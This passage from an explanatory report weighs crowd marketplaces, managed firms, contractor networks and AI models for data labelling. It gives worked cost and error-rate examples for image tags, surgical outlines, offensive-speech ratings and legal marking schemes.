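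A client may want to keep a project secret but have far too much data for its own staff to label. A common compromise is for an internal team to label a small batch, work out the rules and then hand the larger job to a supplier. Because the client keeps people who understand the task, it can more easily judge the supplier's work or replace the supplier later.

### AI-generated labels

AI models are now the main competitor to both marketplaces and firms for many simple labels. At the prices in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a client can label a short text with a model it runs itself for a quarter of a cent or less, far below the price of a crowd. Meta's plan to use fewer outside suppliers is consistent with this trend.

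A model needs little setup and returns labels immediately, so it can cost less than a marketplace for small orders and less than a firm for large ones. It may also keep data more confidential if the client runs it on its own computers. But a model can misapply an instruction in the same way a million times, and running it again won't necessarily reveal the mistake. The client still needs some trustworthy human labels to measure how often the model is wrong.

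Models are least useful as a substitute for human labellers when the client needs something that a model can't supply by definition. If a developer wants tasks that its best model fails, that model's answers will not be enough. If the developer wants to know what people in Nigeria find offensive, a model can only predict the answer, and somebody has to check the prediction by asking people in Nigeria.

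### Four orders

These considerations lead to different choices for different kinds of work:

| Order | Where to start | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A million simple image tags | An AI model, with people checking a sample | Poor results from the model, or a need for human labels throughout |
| Surgical outlines | A managed firm | Patient data that must stay with the client |
| Ratings of offensive speech across countries | One or more marketplaces | A published rule that labellers have to apply consistently |
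| Marking schemes for legal work | A contractor network | Steady demand, which would justify hiring lawyers |

At the example prices, a million image tags would cost $500,000 on a marketplace and $305,000 from a firm. If a model could tag each image for $0.0025, the same price as for a short text, the whole set would cost $2,500. The client could then pay marketplace workers $5,000 to check 10,000 tags chosen at random. If the checkers were right and found 5% of those tags wrong, the error rate for the full set would probably be between 4.6% and 5.4%. A firm could relabel the 50,000 images with the model's lowest confidence scores for another $20,000. The total would be $27,500, less than a tenth of the firm's price for the full order. Even if the model cost ten times as much for images, the total would be $50,000.

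In this order, the client uses a marketplace for the 10,000-item sample and a firm for the 50,000-item batch because the break-even point lies between those sizes. If the sample shows the model repeating a mistake, the client should correct the model's instructions before paying people to fix the results.

The surgical outlines should go to a firm, since firms did this work better and more cheaply in the comparison described earlier. Suppose the client needs 5,000 images labelled. A marketplace charging $2.50 per image would cost $12,500, while a firm charging $1 per image plus a $5,000 setup fee would cost $10,000. If the marketplace's error rate is also ten percentage points higher, the client gets 500 more errors, which add $10,000 at $20 each. The firm would then save the client $12,500 in total.

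An image model might produce the first outlines for the annotators to correct. The client should keep the same team for later batches. It also has to remove anything that could identify a patient. If it can't, under Bloomberg's rule its own employees would have to do the work, despite the higher cost.

Ratings of offensive speech need a different approach because the client wants to learn how opinions vary. A marketplace, or several with members in different countries, can reach more kinds of people than one trained team. Suppose 60% of people in one country find a post offensive and 40% do in another. With 50 raters from each country, the standard error of the difference is about ten percentage points, so the 20-point gap would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Rating 1,000 posts this way in ten countries takes 500,000 ratings, which would cost $25,000 before fees at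 five cents each.

The client should keep every answer, warn people about the material, and pay those who stop early for the ratings they have finished. If the purpose is to enforce a written policy, a managed firm is the better choice.

For legal marking schemes, the client needs qualified people and a reviewer who can send drafts back. Suppose it wants 500 schemes, and each takes four hours to write and one to review. Finishing those 2,500 hours of work within a month would take about 16 full-time lawyers, most of whom would then have nothing to do. A contractor network can assemble such a group more easily than a firm that keeps everyone on salary. If the client wanted 500 schemes every year with no rush, two employed lawyers could do the work and would remember what the client had rejected before.

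Hourly pay is safer than a fixed price per marking scheme, which would reward lawyers for finishing quickly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports separating the easily measured parts of a job from the rest. One person could check citations and arithmetic for a fixed fee, while the lawyers earned an hourly rate for deciding what a good answer should contain. The client should ask the network to keep the same reviewers for later batches. It should also ask the network to store as little as possible about the project, because marking schemes built around a model's failures would be valuable to a competitor. Finally, the client should take legal advice on how closely it can supervise the contractors without risking misclassification.
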